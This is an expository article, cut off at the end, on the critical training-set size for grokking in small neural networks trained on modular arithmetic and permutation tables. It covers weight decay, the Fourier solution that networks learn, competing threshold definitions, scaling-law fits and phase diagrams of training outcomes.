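# The critical training-set size for grokking on algorithmic tasks

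## What the critical training-set size is

The critical training-set size for grokking is the number of examples below which a small neural network, trained on part of a table such as addition modulo 97, fails to predict the rest of the table correctly. Above that size, the network learns to predict the missing entries, often long after it has memorized its training set. Researchers call this late generalization grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI first reported it in *Grokking* (2022).

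Power and colleagues found that, over a range of training-set sizes, final accuracy stayed at 100% while the training time needed to reach it grew quickly as the set shrank. In most learning problems, a smaller training set gives a worse model. A network that has not learned the rule from a small training set may therefore have too little data, or it may just need more time.

### The task

Addition modulo p adds two numbers from 0 to p − 1, called residues, and subtracts p if the sum is p or more. The number p is called the modulus. Modulo 5, for example, 4 + 3 = 2. Here is the addition table for p = 5 with ten of its 25 entries missing.

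| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | ? |
| **2** | 2 | ? | ? | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 |

The network trains on the 15 filled cells and is tested on the ten blanks. A person finds this easy because they already know what the digits mean, but the network starts without that knowledge. Power and colleagues gave every residue its own abstract symbol, with no decimal notation behind it. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used one-hot vectors, which are lists of p numbers with a 1 in the residue's position and 0 everywhere else. Any two such vectors are equally far apart, so nothing in the input shows that 3 and 4 are neighbours or that adding 0 changes nothing. The network turns each symbol into a list of adjustable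 numbers, its embedding. Anything the embedding encodes about a residue has to come from the equations that contain that residue.

As Power and colleagues point out, multiplying the nonzero residues modulo a prime p is therefore the same task for the network as adding modulo p − 1. Renaming the symbols turns one table into the other.

The tables in published experiments are larger. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs with p = 97, and 12,769 with p = 113, the modulus Nanda and colleagues used. The training fraction is the share of a table's pairs used for training. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses a fraction of 20% at p = 97, which gives 1,882 pairs for training and leaves 7,527 for testing. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs at p = 113, or about 3,830, and tested on all the rest. Because the table is finite, the test set can include every unseen pair, so test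 accuracy has no sampling error.

### Memorizing, generalizing and weight decay

Training accuracy is the share of training pairs that the network answers correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for the pairs held out of training. Random guessing scores about 1% at p = 97. A network with near-perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy has overfitted, meaning it has memorized its examples without learning the rule behind them. Grokking is when such a network's test accuracy rises much later. In Power and colleagues' best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half the table used for training, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps (weight updates), but test accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level.

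Why would anything still change once the training answers are all correct? Part of the usual answer is weight decay, a training term that steadily shrinks the weights. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the network fits its examples. Weight decay adds a penalty on the parameter norm ‖θ‖, the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total as

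L(θ) = L_fit(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ‖²,

where α sets the strength of the decay. L_fit keeps falling as the network gives the correct answers higher scores, which usually takes larger weights, and the penalty pulls the other way. So a network with 100% training accuracy is not at rest. It can still lower its total loss by finding a way to produce the same scores with smaller weights.

Some researchers find weight decay necessary for grokking, while others find it merely helpful, according to *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026). Differences in the amount of training data may explain some of this disagreement. Nanda and colleagues' networks, trained on 30% of the table, did not grok without some form of regularization (techniques that reduce overfitting). Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, reached perfect test accuracy without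 weight decay, but they used 80% of the table and a different architecture.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, sort training runs into four outcomes, with cut-offs in accuracy and training time to separate them:

- Comprehension: the network fits its training data and generalizes promptly.
- Grokking: it fits the training data first and generalizes after a delay.
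- Memorization: it fits the training data and does not generalize.
- Confusion: it fails to fit even the training data.

With plenty of data, training and test accuracy tend to rise more or less together, an outcome called comprehension. As the training set shrinks, test accuracy starts to lag behind training accuracy, and the outcome becomes grokking. The critical training-set size is the point at which shrinking the set further changes the outcome from grokking to memorization.

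### What the network learns when it generalizes

Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer (a small version of the architecture behind today's language models) that had grokked addition modulo 113. They found that it computes the answer by placing the residues on a circle and adding angles.

Adding angles on a circle reproduces the modulo-5 addition table. If the five residues are placed 72° apart, starting with 0 at 0°, then 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. A full turn on the circle corresponds to subtracting 5, so the result matches 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5.

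In the network the same thing happens with sines and cosines. Write w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is a frequency: it fixes how many times the residues wind around the circle. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The middle layers multiply these together according to the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and its partner for the sine. The output layer then gives every candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest, at 1, exactly when c equals a + b modulo p. For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, the candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score about 0.31, and 0 and 4 score about −0.81.

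At p = 113 a single frequency separates the candidates poorly, because one step around the circle is only about 3° and the runner-up scores 0.998. The network compensates by adding several frequencies, whose waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues examined used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Deleting any one of these from the network's output raised the loss considerably, while deleting other frequencies did not, which is good evidence that the network computes its answers this way.

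This Fourier solution uses the same few waves to compute the answers for all 12,769 pairs, whether the training set held 3,000 of them or 10,000, while a memorized solution has to store something for each training example. Much of the theory of the critical training-set size is based on this difference.

### Two definitions of the threshold

Most experiments measure the *threshold within a step budget*, which is the smallest training set from which the network generalizes within a fixed number of training steps. Power and colleagues allowed 100,000 steps in most of their experiments. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) counts a run as non-grokking if its test accuracy has not passed 95% by step 150,000. The threshold depends on both the step budget and the accuracy cutoff, which the experimenter chooses.

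The measured threshold depends on how long the networks are trained. In *ILDR* (2026), a paper on early signs of grokking, the networks generalized after 15,800 steps with a training fraction of 20%, after 3,800 with 30%, and after roughly 3,000 with 40% or 50%. An experimenter who stopped every run at step 10,000 would put the threshold between 20% and 30%, while one who stopped at step 20,000 would put it at 20% or lower.

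The *threshold at convergence* is the training-set size at which the solution favoured after unlimited training changes from memorizing to generalizing. Varma and colleagues introduced it as the critical dataset size. In their account, the network contains two families of internal mechanisms, or circuits: a memorizing circuit, which stores the training answers, and a generalizing circuit, which computes the rule. Weight decay favours whichever circuit produces a given output score with a smaller parameter norm. Each extra example increases the norm the memorizing circuit needs but doesn't change the norm the generalizing circuit needs. The memorizing circuit therefore has the smaller norm when the training set is very small, and the threshold is the size at which the two norms are equal. If this is right, training for longer on a set below the threshold does not lead to generalization. Even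 a network that already computes the rule should lose it if training continues on too small a set, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking.

This definition depends on weight decay, or on something else in training with a similar effect. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete for networks that grok without weight decay. Liu and colleagues use "critical training-set size" in a third sense, to mean the least data that can determine the right arrangement of the embeddings. This is a condition on the information in the examples and does not directly concern which circuit is more efficient.

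One experiment rarely measures both thresholds because training near the threshold at convergence takes too long. According to Varma and colleagues, the number of steps needed to grok rises faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks. In 2023 they placed the threshold at convergence well below the smallest training set on which anyone had demonstrated grokking, so a newly initialized network trained near that size will almost always run out of training budget before it groks. They trained such networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples at p = 113 (12% to 16% of the table). Some runs stayed at middling test accuracy for millions of epochs, or passes through the training set, before they generalized fully, and Varma and colleagues guess that other runs would have got further with more training.

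One shortcut is to take a network that has already grokked, cut down its training set and see whether it keeps the rule. This reaches the end state much faster, but it doesn't show how long a new network would need to find the rule from the same examples. It therefore can't determine the smallest training set that lets a network grok within a given number of steps.

In *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), networks trained on modular addition kept changing long after they had generalized. In the runs that grokked fastest, the effective rank of the embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions they use, fell from about 50 at grokking to about 7 at step 200,000. Stopping a run when test accuracy reaches the threshold therefore gives a time to generalize, but the network may not yet have settled into its final solution.

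### Fractions, counts and swapped pairs

A critical training-set size can be expressed as a fraction of the table or as a number of examples. The choice makes no difference for a single modulus p, but it matters when comparing moduli because the table grows with the square of p. A training fraction of 30% is about 2,823 examples at p = 97 and 3,831 at p = 113, while 2,823 examples are only about 22% of the table at p = 113.

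If the critical number of examples grew in proportion to p, the critical fraction would shrink like 1/p. Researchers could then correctly report either that larger moduli need more data or that they need less, depending on whether they measured the number of examples or the fraction. A constant critical fraction is a very demanding requirement, since it means the number of examples grows like p². *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that networks in the kernel regime need at least a constant fraction of the whole table. In this regime, which occurs early in training or in very wide networks, a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features.

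The fraction also depends on what counts as one example. Liu and colleagues treat i + j and j + i as the same sample in their toy model, which leaves p(p + 1)/2 samples, or 55 instead of 100 for p = 10. Most other experiments count the two orders separately and split them at random, so many test pairs are training pairs in reverse order. In the modulo-5 table above, seven of the ten blanks have their reversed pair filled in. For example, 3 + 4 is missing but 4 + 3 is there.

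A commutative task (one where order does not matter) is easier than its training fraction suggests. With a random 30% of the ordered table, about 30% of the test pairs have their swapped partner in the training set. The training set also covers about 51% of the unordered pairs, since a pair is missing only if both of its orders are. A network that had memorized its examples and learned only that order is irrelevant would score around 30% on the test. Some architectures ignore order by design. For example, a network that begins by summing the two embeddings gives the same output for a + b and b + a. Power and colleagues found that symmetric operations tend to need less data than closely related asymmetric ones, and they suspected that this was partly because a transformer can easily learn to ignore the order of its inputs.

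Where the symmetry is not built in, though, the network has to learn it. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) reports that networks under standard training did not consistently give the same answer for a + b and b + a, even on the training data, until they grokked. Hwang and Park likewise find that networks generalize as their answers begin to obey the task's symmetries, and they argue that swapped pairs in the training set help the network learn the symmetry.

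Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, tested the effect by removing the swapped pairs. At p = 53, with half of the data for training, their two-layer network grokked on the full table. When they kept only one order of each pair, test accuracy never rose above 0.85. Removing the swapped pairs also roughly halves the number of examples, so they raised p to 75, which brings the one-order table back to about the original size (2,850 pairs against 2,809). Accuracy improved substantially but still fell short of 100%. The remaining gap can't be attributed to the lost symmetry alone, because about the same number of examples covers 75 residues instead of 53, so each residue appears in fewer equations. At p = 53, the network did generalize on the one-order table when the training fraction was raised to 80%.

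## Experiments that vary the training fraction

In the basic experiment, researchers keep the task and network fixed and vary the share of the table used for training. They record the network's accuracy on the entries left out of training and the number of steps it takes to reach that accuracy. Power and colleagues did this first and found that training time grows very steeply as the training set shrinks. A much larger sweep from 2026 found far gentler growth. For a cut from 30% of the table to 25%, the two results differ by a factor of roughly four or five. The growth rate determines how far extra training can make up for missing data.

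### The original curves

Power and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 non-embedding parameters. Most of their tasks were operations modulo 97. Others used S5, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. Multiplying two reorderings means doing one after the other, and the full multiplication table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

Their data-efficiency curves plot the best test accuracy within 100,000 steps against the training fraction, averaged over three seeds (repeat runs with different random choices). The curves depend heavily on the operation and the training method. Weight decay more than halves the data needed compared with most alternatives. Averaging makes the curves a little hard to interpret near the threshold, because a mean accuracy of 67% could come from three networks that each partly learned the task, or from two that solved it and one that failed.

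The runs for the learning-time curve had a larger budget of 500,000 steps and used seven seeds. The curve shows the median number of steps until test accuracy on the S5 product first reached 99%. When the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised this median by 40–50%. Here "1%" probably means one percentage point of the table, or 144 equations. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the set shrank, so almost all the extra time came between memorizing and generalizing.

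Power and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, meaning that each equal cut in data multiplies the time by the same factor. They saw a similar pattern on every task on which their networks generalized, but they give a growth rate only for S5.

### Other networks, other thresholds

Nanda and colleagues varied the training fraction for their one-layer transformer at p = 113. They trained each network for up to 40,000 full-batch epochs, each of which was one step. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the table did not generalize in that time. Those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, taking longer with less data, and those trained on 60% or more generalized at once. All the networks memorized their training data at about the same speed. The threshold within this step budget therefore lies between 2,554 and 3,831 examples.

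The delay also disappeared when the data was unlimited. On a different task, adding five-digit numbers, the network trained on newly drawn examples at every step, and its training and test losses fell together. But it grokked when it was restricted to 700 examples.

Does a network fail on a small training set because it is unable to represent the rule? Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, answered this for a very simple network by writing down weights that solve the task. The network has two layers of weights and an activation function that squares its input. For a frequency k, with w = 2πk/p as before, a hidden unit receives a and b and computes

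(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))²,

where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed shifts of the two waves. Expanding the square produces a product of two cosines, and that product contains the term cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂), which depends only on the sum. The output layer multiplies this by a matching wave for each candidate answer, with a shift of φ₁ + φ₂. Added up over many hidden units, these waves single out the correct answer, as they do in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. These weights work for the whole table whatever part of it the experimenter trains on, so a network of this kind that fails at a small fraction has the capacity for the rule. Training has not led it there.

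Gromov then trained the network by plain gradient descent with no regularization, and it still grokked when the fraction was large enough. The time to grok changed abruptly at a fraction that differed between optimizers (the procedures that use errors to update the weights). Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, reduced both the time and the data needed. AdamW, the optimizer with weight decay that most grokking experiments use, appeared to need less data than plain gradient descent. However, run times near the critical fraction are so long that its precise value is hard to determine, and Gromov could not rule out that plain gradient descent would also grok at a fraction of about 20% after an extremely long time.

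Even for one task, the threshold depends on details of the implementation. *Exploring Grokking* (Hu, Zhou and Yu, 2024) trained transformers on addition modulo 97 using two implementations. With OpenAI's original code, test accuracy started to rise only when about 40% of the table was used for training. With a one-layer transformer and a simpler encoding of the problem, the network generalized fully at 30% after 9,100 steps but failed at 15% after 25,000 epochs. The paper attributes the difference to the encoding, but the simpler version also had fewer layers and used full-batch training, so the comparison can't isolate the encoding's effect.

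### A power law from 384 configurations

All of these studies varied the training fraction under a small number of training settings. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking*, Kataria instead varied the fraction and other settings together and fitted a formula to the results. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* describes the sweep more fully. The networks had two hidden layers and no attention, and were trained on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. The sweep combined both tasks with three widths, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and four training fractions (30%, 50%, 70% and 97%), for a total of 384 configurations with one seed each.

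Of these runs, 28 broke down during training. Another 59 did not reach 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps, and 297 did. The fit to those 297 is

T ∝ H^−0.27 D^−2.04 η^−0.50 λ^−0.64,

where T is the number of steps until the network generalizes, H the width, D the training fraction, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the fraction cuts the time to about a quarter. The formula has an R² of 0.73, so it accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time.

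The exponent for the training fraction is fairly stable within the sweep. It is −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division, and it moves only from −2.15 to −1.88 as the accuracy cutoff rises from 85% to 99%. But it does depend on the other training settings. R² rises to 0.82 when the formula allows the effects to interact, and one of the clearest interactions is that extra data speeds up generalization more when weight decay is weak. The exponent of −2.04 is therefore an average over quite different training conditions.

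Kataria suggests that practitioners could use the law to set compute budgets without pilot runs. This seems optimistic for small training sets. When *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* tests the version of the formula that includes interactions on a training fraction left out of the fit, the typical prediction is off by a factor of about 1.5, and one in ten is off by a factor of more than 2.65. The formula also gives a finite time for every configuration, including the 59 that had not generalized when training stopped.

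### How fast does the time grow?

The rule from Power and colleagues multiplies the time by 1.4 to 1.5 for every percentage point removed. A cut from 30% to 25% therefore multiplies it by between 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, whereas the power law gives (30/25)^2.04 ≈ 1.45. The two predictions diverge quickly if both rules are extended down to 10%, although neither research group measured fractions that low.

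| Cut in training fraction | Time multiplied by, at 40–50% per point | Time multiplied by, under D^−2.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 25% | 5.4 to 7.6 | 1.45 |
| 30% to 20% | 29 to 58 | 2.3 |
| 30% to 10% | about 840 to 3,300 | 9.4 |

Even the first row takes the power law outside its data, since the smallest fraction in the sweep was 30%.

Neither the accuracy cutoff nor the unit of time explains the gap. Power and colleagues measured the time to 99% test accuracy and Kataria the time to 95%, but the exponent hardly changes with the cutoff. Power and colleagues trained on batches of 512 examples, so a given number of steps makes more passes through a smaller training set. Measuring time in epochs instead of steps would therefore make their growth even steeper.

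The task and the architecture are harder to rule out. Reordering five objects is a different problem from modular arithmetic, and the order of its two inputs matters. However, Power and colleagues report the same exponential growth on their other tasks. They used a transformer, whereas the sweep used simpler networks. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* notes that nobody had measured the corresponding exponent for networks with attention.

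The 59 unsuccessful runs probably cluster at small training fractions, and if so, leaving them out makes the fitted power law too shallow. Suppose that every run trained on half the table generalizes after 20,000 steps, and that of the runs trained on 30% of it, half need 100,000 steps and half need 300,000. A budget of 150,000 steps would exclude the slower half. The remaining runs would show a fivefold slowdown, while the average over all the runs is nearly ninefold (averaging the logarithms, as the fit does).

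*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* checks for this by fitting a survival model to all 356 runs that did not break down. The model treats an unfinished run as one whose time is longer than 150,000 steps. It ranks two runs in the right order about 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and its effects point in the same directions as those in the main fit. This agreement supports the signs of the exponents, but it does not show how steep the effect of data would be with the unfinished runs included.

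Distance from the threshold is the explanation that fits best. Three of the sweep's four fractions are 50% or higher, where Nanda and colleagues' networks showed little or no delay. Power and colleagues took their growth rate from a narrow range near the point where their networks stopped generalizing in time. Both measurements can be right if the curve is nearly flat far from the threshold and steep close to it.

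An exponent of about −2 over a wide range of training fractions is compatible with very steep growth at the bottom of that range, as a made-up curve shows. If the time is proportional to 1/(D − 24%), it becomes infinite at a fraction of 24%. As the fraction falls from 97% to 30%, the time grows about twelvefold, compared with elevenfold under the fitted power law. From 30% to 25% it grows sixfold, which is within the range from Power and colleagues. Nobody has fitted this curve to the two datasets, and two different networks are unlikely to share one threshold.

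Other evidence comes from networks trained under the same conditions apart from the training fraction. If the *ILDR* times given earlier are described by a power law in the training fraction over each interval, the exponent is about 0 between 50% and 40% of the table, −0.8 between 40% and 30%, and −3.5 between 30% and 20%. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that networks on a modular arithmetic task still grokked when the fraction fell from 33% to 31% and 30%, but even this small reduction increased the number of epochs needed.

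Nanda and colleagues' results also count against extending the power law to smaller training fractions, at least for transformers. Their networks took about 10,000 epochs to generalize with a training fraction of 30%. With an exponent of −2.04, they should have needed about 23,000 epochs at 20%, but they did not generalize within the 40,000 allowed. If the time instead rose by 40–50% for each percentage point removed from the training fraction, they would have needed about 290,000 to 580,000 epochs.

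*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) interprets the original curves similarly. It argues that Power and colleagues' networks generalize perfectly only above some critical training fraction, and that grokking is pronounced near that fraction because training is generically slow where two solutions exchange stability. A ball rolling in an almost flat valley likewise takes a long time to reach the bottom. The paper derives this slowdown in a much simpler classification problem, so applying it to modular arithmetic is an analogy supported by the shape of the curves.

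Whether a threshold at convergence exists depends on how the time to generalize grows as the training fraction shrinks. If the growth stayed exponential or followed a power law at all fractions, every training set would eventually be large enough. A true threshold requires the time to become infinite at some positive fraction, as one toy theory of the embeddings predicts. Varma and colleagues' finding that the time grows faster than exponentially points towards this, but the five-point range in the S5 experiment is too narrow to settle it. Over that range, the made-up curve above rises by an average of 43% per point, and an experimenter with seven seeds could easily mistake it for an exponential.

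### What a step budget cannot show

If a network's test accuracy is still at chance when training reaches its step limit, the experimenter can't tell from that accuracy alone whether more steps would have raised it.

In the million-step division run described earlier, for example, Power and colleagues switched off weight decay and extended the training budget to show how late generalization can come. They saw very little sign of it before step 100,000. Under their usual budget, this network would have counted as memorizing and never generalizing.

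The training loss may be a better sign of whether a network will grok. In Gromov's experiments, it levelled off in the networks that kept memorizing solutions, while in those that grokked it fell slowly for a long time and then somewhat faster. This is hard to use as a stopping rule because a very slow decline looks level over any short stretch.

How much a larger step budget would lower the measured threshold depends on how fast the required number of steps grows as the training fraction shrinks. If it grows by 40–50% per percentage point, ten times as many steps would lower the threshold by only six or seven points. Under the power law, they would lower it from 30% to just below 10%. The steeper 40–50% growth would explain why thresholds measured with quite different budgets often fall between 20% and 40%, and why a threshold can look like a fixed property of the task.

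Longer training has led to generalization in some cases that looked like failures. Nanda and colleagues stopped their 20% runs at 40,000 epochs, whereas some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalized after millions of epochs from even smaller training sets. The two groups' settings may differ, but the shorter runs don't establish that 20% of the table is too little.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found the same kind of false failure when they varied the weight norm instead of the data. They recorded the parameter norm at which freely trained networks grokked. At p = 59, it stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training fraction rose from 30% to 65%. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. Near the natural value, each extra 10% of norm roughly doubled the time to generalize,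 so a network held at a high norm could exceed the training budget before generalizing and appear unable to grok. Truong and colleagues conclude that a high norm delays generalization without preventing it. Too little data might still prevent it, because shrinking the training set also changes which solution weight decay favors.

Results near the threshold also vary by random seed, which makes the threshold harder to locate. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on formulas such as (a·b + c·d) modulo 10, where the four inputs are single digits and the table has 10,000 entries. Ootani counted a run as successful if it reached 70% accuracy on held-out inputs. None of ten seeds succeeded with about 8% of the table, four of ten did with 20%, and all ten did with 30%. With only one run at 20%, Ootani could have concluded that the threshold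 was either above or below that fraction.

Three runs are not much more reliable than one. For the related formula (a + b)·(c + d), a pilot at a 20% training fraction gave no successes in three seeds, and a later test gave three successes in ten. If the true success rate is 30%, three failures in a row happen about a third of the time. Ootani also varied the number of processor threads, which affects only the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers. This flipped 49 of 300 matched runs between success and failure, with no detectable change in the overall success rate. Ootani's networks had some earlier training on ordinary text and generalized soon after memorizing, so the exact rates may not carry over to standard grokking experiments. The small-sample problem does carry over, and it affects both the three-seed data-efficiency curves and the one-seed sweep.

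Experimenters can avoid recording an unfinished run as a failure. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok* (2026), a study of modular division with half the table used for training, lists 370 of its 17,360 run outcomes as unresolved. Experimenters can also report the median time over seeds, which is known as long as more than half the runs finish. With seven seeds, as in the S5 experiment, the median is the fourth-fastest time, so three runs can run out of time without affecting it. At smaller fractions, where most runs run out of time, the data give only a lower limit on the median.

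## Phase diagrams of the four outcomes

In physics, a phase diagram might show whether water is solid, liquid or gas at each temperature and pressure. In grokking research, each point on the diagram is a combination of training settings, and its color shows the outcome of the run: comprehension, grokking, memorization or confusion. If one axis is the training fraction, the critical training-set size appears as the border of the memorization region. Liu and colleagues, who made the original diagrams, instead kept the training set fixed and varied how the network learns from it.

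### The original criteria

Liu and colleagues classify each run by the steps at which its training accuracy and its test accuracy (which they call validation accuracy) first pass 90%.

| Outcome | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two is under 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | No |
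| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

The 1,000-step cutoff is a convention. A run with a gap of 990 steps counts as comprehension and one with a gap of 1,010 steps as grokking, although their accuracy curves would look the same.

### Learning rate against weight decay

Most of the diagrams come from a toy network that represents each number from 0 to 9 by an embedding, here a single adjustable value. The network adds the embeddings of its two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that turns it into an answer. The task is addition without a modulus, so the answers run from 0 to 18. Of the 55 unordered pairs, 45 are used for training and 10 for testing, so exceeding 90% test accuracy requires getting all ten right.

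One diagram plots the learning rate of the embeddings against that of the decoder. A fast decoder with slow embeddings memorizes. A very slow decoder with fast embeddings generalizes, but slowly, because the decoder still has much to learn. Comprehension requires embeddings that learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

The other diagrams fix the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001. Their axes are the decoder's learning rate, from 0.00001 to 0.01, and its weight decay, from 0 to 10 or 20. Liu and colleagues drew two of them for addition, with different loss functions, and one for S3, the group of all six ways to reorder three objects. S3 has a table of 36 products, of which 24 were for training and 12 for testing. The layout is similar in all three:

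- Memorization is in the top right corner, where the decoder learns fast and has little weight decay.
- Confusion is in the bottom right corner, where the decoder learns fast and has strong weight decay.
- Grokking lies between memorization and comprehension.

A fast decoder with little weight decay memorizes because its weights can grow large, which lets its output change sharply between nearby inputs. It can then learn a separate answer for each training sum, however the embeddings are arranged. After that, hardly any error remains, and only error moves the embeddings, since they have no weight decay of their own. They stay disordered, and a test pair such as 5 + 9 lands where the decoder has learned nothing useful. With a slower decoder, the error lasts longer and the embeddings keep moving. If they end up evenly spaced, 5 + 9 lands on the same point as 6 + 8, so a decoder that has learned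 one of these sums also gets the other right. Liu and colleagues describe this as a competition between the embeddings and the decoder.

Strong weight decay causes the opposite problem by keeping the decoder's weights so small that its output barely varies, so the network cannot produce 19 different answers even for its training pairs. AdamW's form of weight decay probably explains why this happens on the side of the diagram with high decoder learning rates. At each step, AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 10, each decoder weight shrinks by 10% per step unless the training error offsets the decay. The embeddings move by only about 0.001 per step, so the decoder's initial weights are gone long before the embeddings become organized. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the same decay removes only 0.01%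 per step, which gives the embeddings thousands of steps to become organized.

Liu and colleagues drew a similar diagram for a transformer on addition modulo 53, again applying weight decay only to the decoder. Some weight decay made generalization much faster here, unlike in the toy network. They suspect this is because the transformer's embeddings have 256 values per residue instead of one, which gives it far more room to memorize, so it needs some weight decay to push it towards a simpler solution.

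Further phase diagrams for the toy network plot other settings in place of weight decay. Small batches with a slow-learning decoder led to grokking, while large batches with the same decoder led to comprehension. Starting the embeddings closer together also favored comprehension. Weight decay on the embeddings made little difference.

None of these diagrams shows a critical training-set size, because each one uses a single fixed split of the data. The toy network produced all four outcomes even though it trained on 82% of the addition table, about twice the critical fraction of roughly 40% that Liu and colleagues' theory predicts for this task. A run that memorizes therefore doesn't show that the training set is too small, since a different learning rate might have led to generalization from the same 45 pairs.

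*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* also plots learning rate against weight decay. Nearly all runs generalized with a weight decay of 1 or more, and fewer than 60% did with a decay of 0.1. The sweep varied the training fraction, but each point in the diagram pools the runs from all four fractions, both tasks and all three widths, so the diagram can't show whether the failures came from the smallest training sets. The paper's "grokking rate" also counts every run that reached 95% test accuracy in time, including some with a gap of only 100 steps, which Liu and colleagues would call comprehension.

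### Training fraction on an axis

The experiment by Nanda and colleagues described earlier amounts to a one-row phase diagram. As the training fraction falls, the outcome changes from comprehension to grokking to memorization.

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on deep learning theory, adds regularization strength as another axis. In its diagram, memorization occupies the region with little data and weak regularization, and grokking is most visible near the border with rule learning. The diagram is a sketch, not a measurement, and the text warns against treating it as a universal law.

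Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, plotted phase diagrams with the training fraction on one axis and, on the other, the share of training pairs whose correct answers were replaced with random ones. Each diagram covers 17 training fractions from 10% to 90% and 19 levels of corruption from 0% to 90%, and each strength of regularization has its own diagram. In the main experiments, the networks had two layers of weights and a squaring activation function, like Gromov's, and trained on addition modulo 97 for 2,000 steps.

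Corrupted answers make new outcomes possible. Suppose the network trains on half the table, or 4,704 pairs, and 35% of these have random answers. The network can learn the rule and also memorize the wrong answers, which brings both training and test accuracy close to 100%. Doshi and colleagues call this coexistence. In what they call full inversion, the network learns the rule but ignores the wrong answers, so it scores only about 65% on the training pairs but 100% on the test pairs. In partial inversion, it memorizes only some of the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues' four outcomes don't include a network that passes 90% on the test pairs but never on the training pairs.

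At this point in the diagram, Doshi and colleagues found coexistence without weight decay, partial inversion with a weight decay of 5 and full inversion with a weight decay of 15. With a weight decay of 20, the network generalized, but then both accuracies fell as its weights shrank towards zero. They call this forgetting, and it occurred only with certain activation functions and with optimizers that adapt their step sizes, such as AdamW.

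Without regularization, partial inversion occurs only when training data are plentiful. With less data, the network memorizes the wrong answers too, and with very little, it memorizes everything and scores no better than chance on the test pairs. A smaller training set tolerates less corruption before this last change happens because it contains fewer correct answers. At 35% corruption, half the table contains about 3,060 correct answers and a fifth contains about 1,220. Weight decay moves the border of the memorization region to smaller training fractions.

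This border marks where networks stop generalizing within a training budget of only 2,000 steps. Doshi and colleagues also classify networks by their final accuracy, with a cutoff of 90%, so their diagrams do not separate comprehension from grokking or show where delayed generalization begins.

The corrupted answers also made it possible to see which parts of a network memorize. Doshi and colleagues scored each hidden unit by how far its weights resemble a single wave. To calculate the score, they split the weights into frequencies with amplitudes u₁, u₂ and so on, and took

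IPR = Σ uⱼ⁴ / (Σ uⱼ²)².

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 if all the strength is in one component and 1/m if it is spread equally over m components. In a network showing coexistence, the units' IPR scores formed two groups. When Doshi and colleagues deleted units starting with the lowest scores, the network lost the wrong answers it had memorized but kept its high test accuracy. When they started with the highest scores, test accuracy fell and the memorized answers remained. The rule and the memorized answers were thus largely in different units. A network near the border of the memorization region can therefore learn the rule without first losing the memorized answers.

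### Larger moduli with half the table

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, returned to learning rate and weight decay as axes but drew the diagram for seven moduli from 97 to 1997. The task was x^y, one residue raised to the power of another. They trained on half of all possible pairs for each modulus, so the training set grew from about 4,700 pairs to about two million.

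Their criteria differ from those of Liu and colleagues. A run generalizes if its final training and test accuracy are both at least 95%. A generalizing run counts as comprehension if test accuracy was at least 50% when training accuracy first reached 95%, and as grokking if it was lower. If only the final training accuracy is at least 95%, the run counts as memorization, and if neither is, it counts as confusion.

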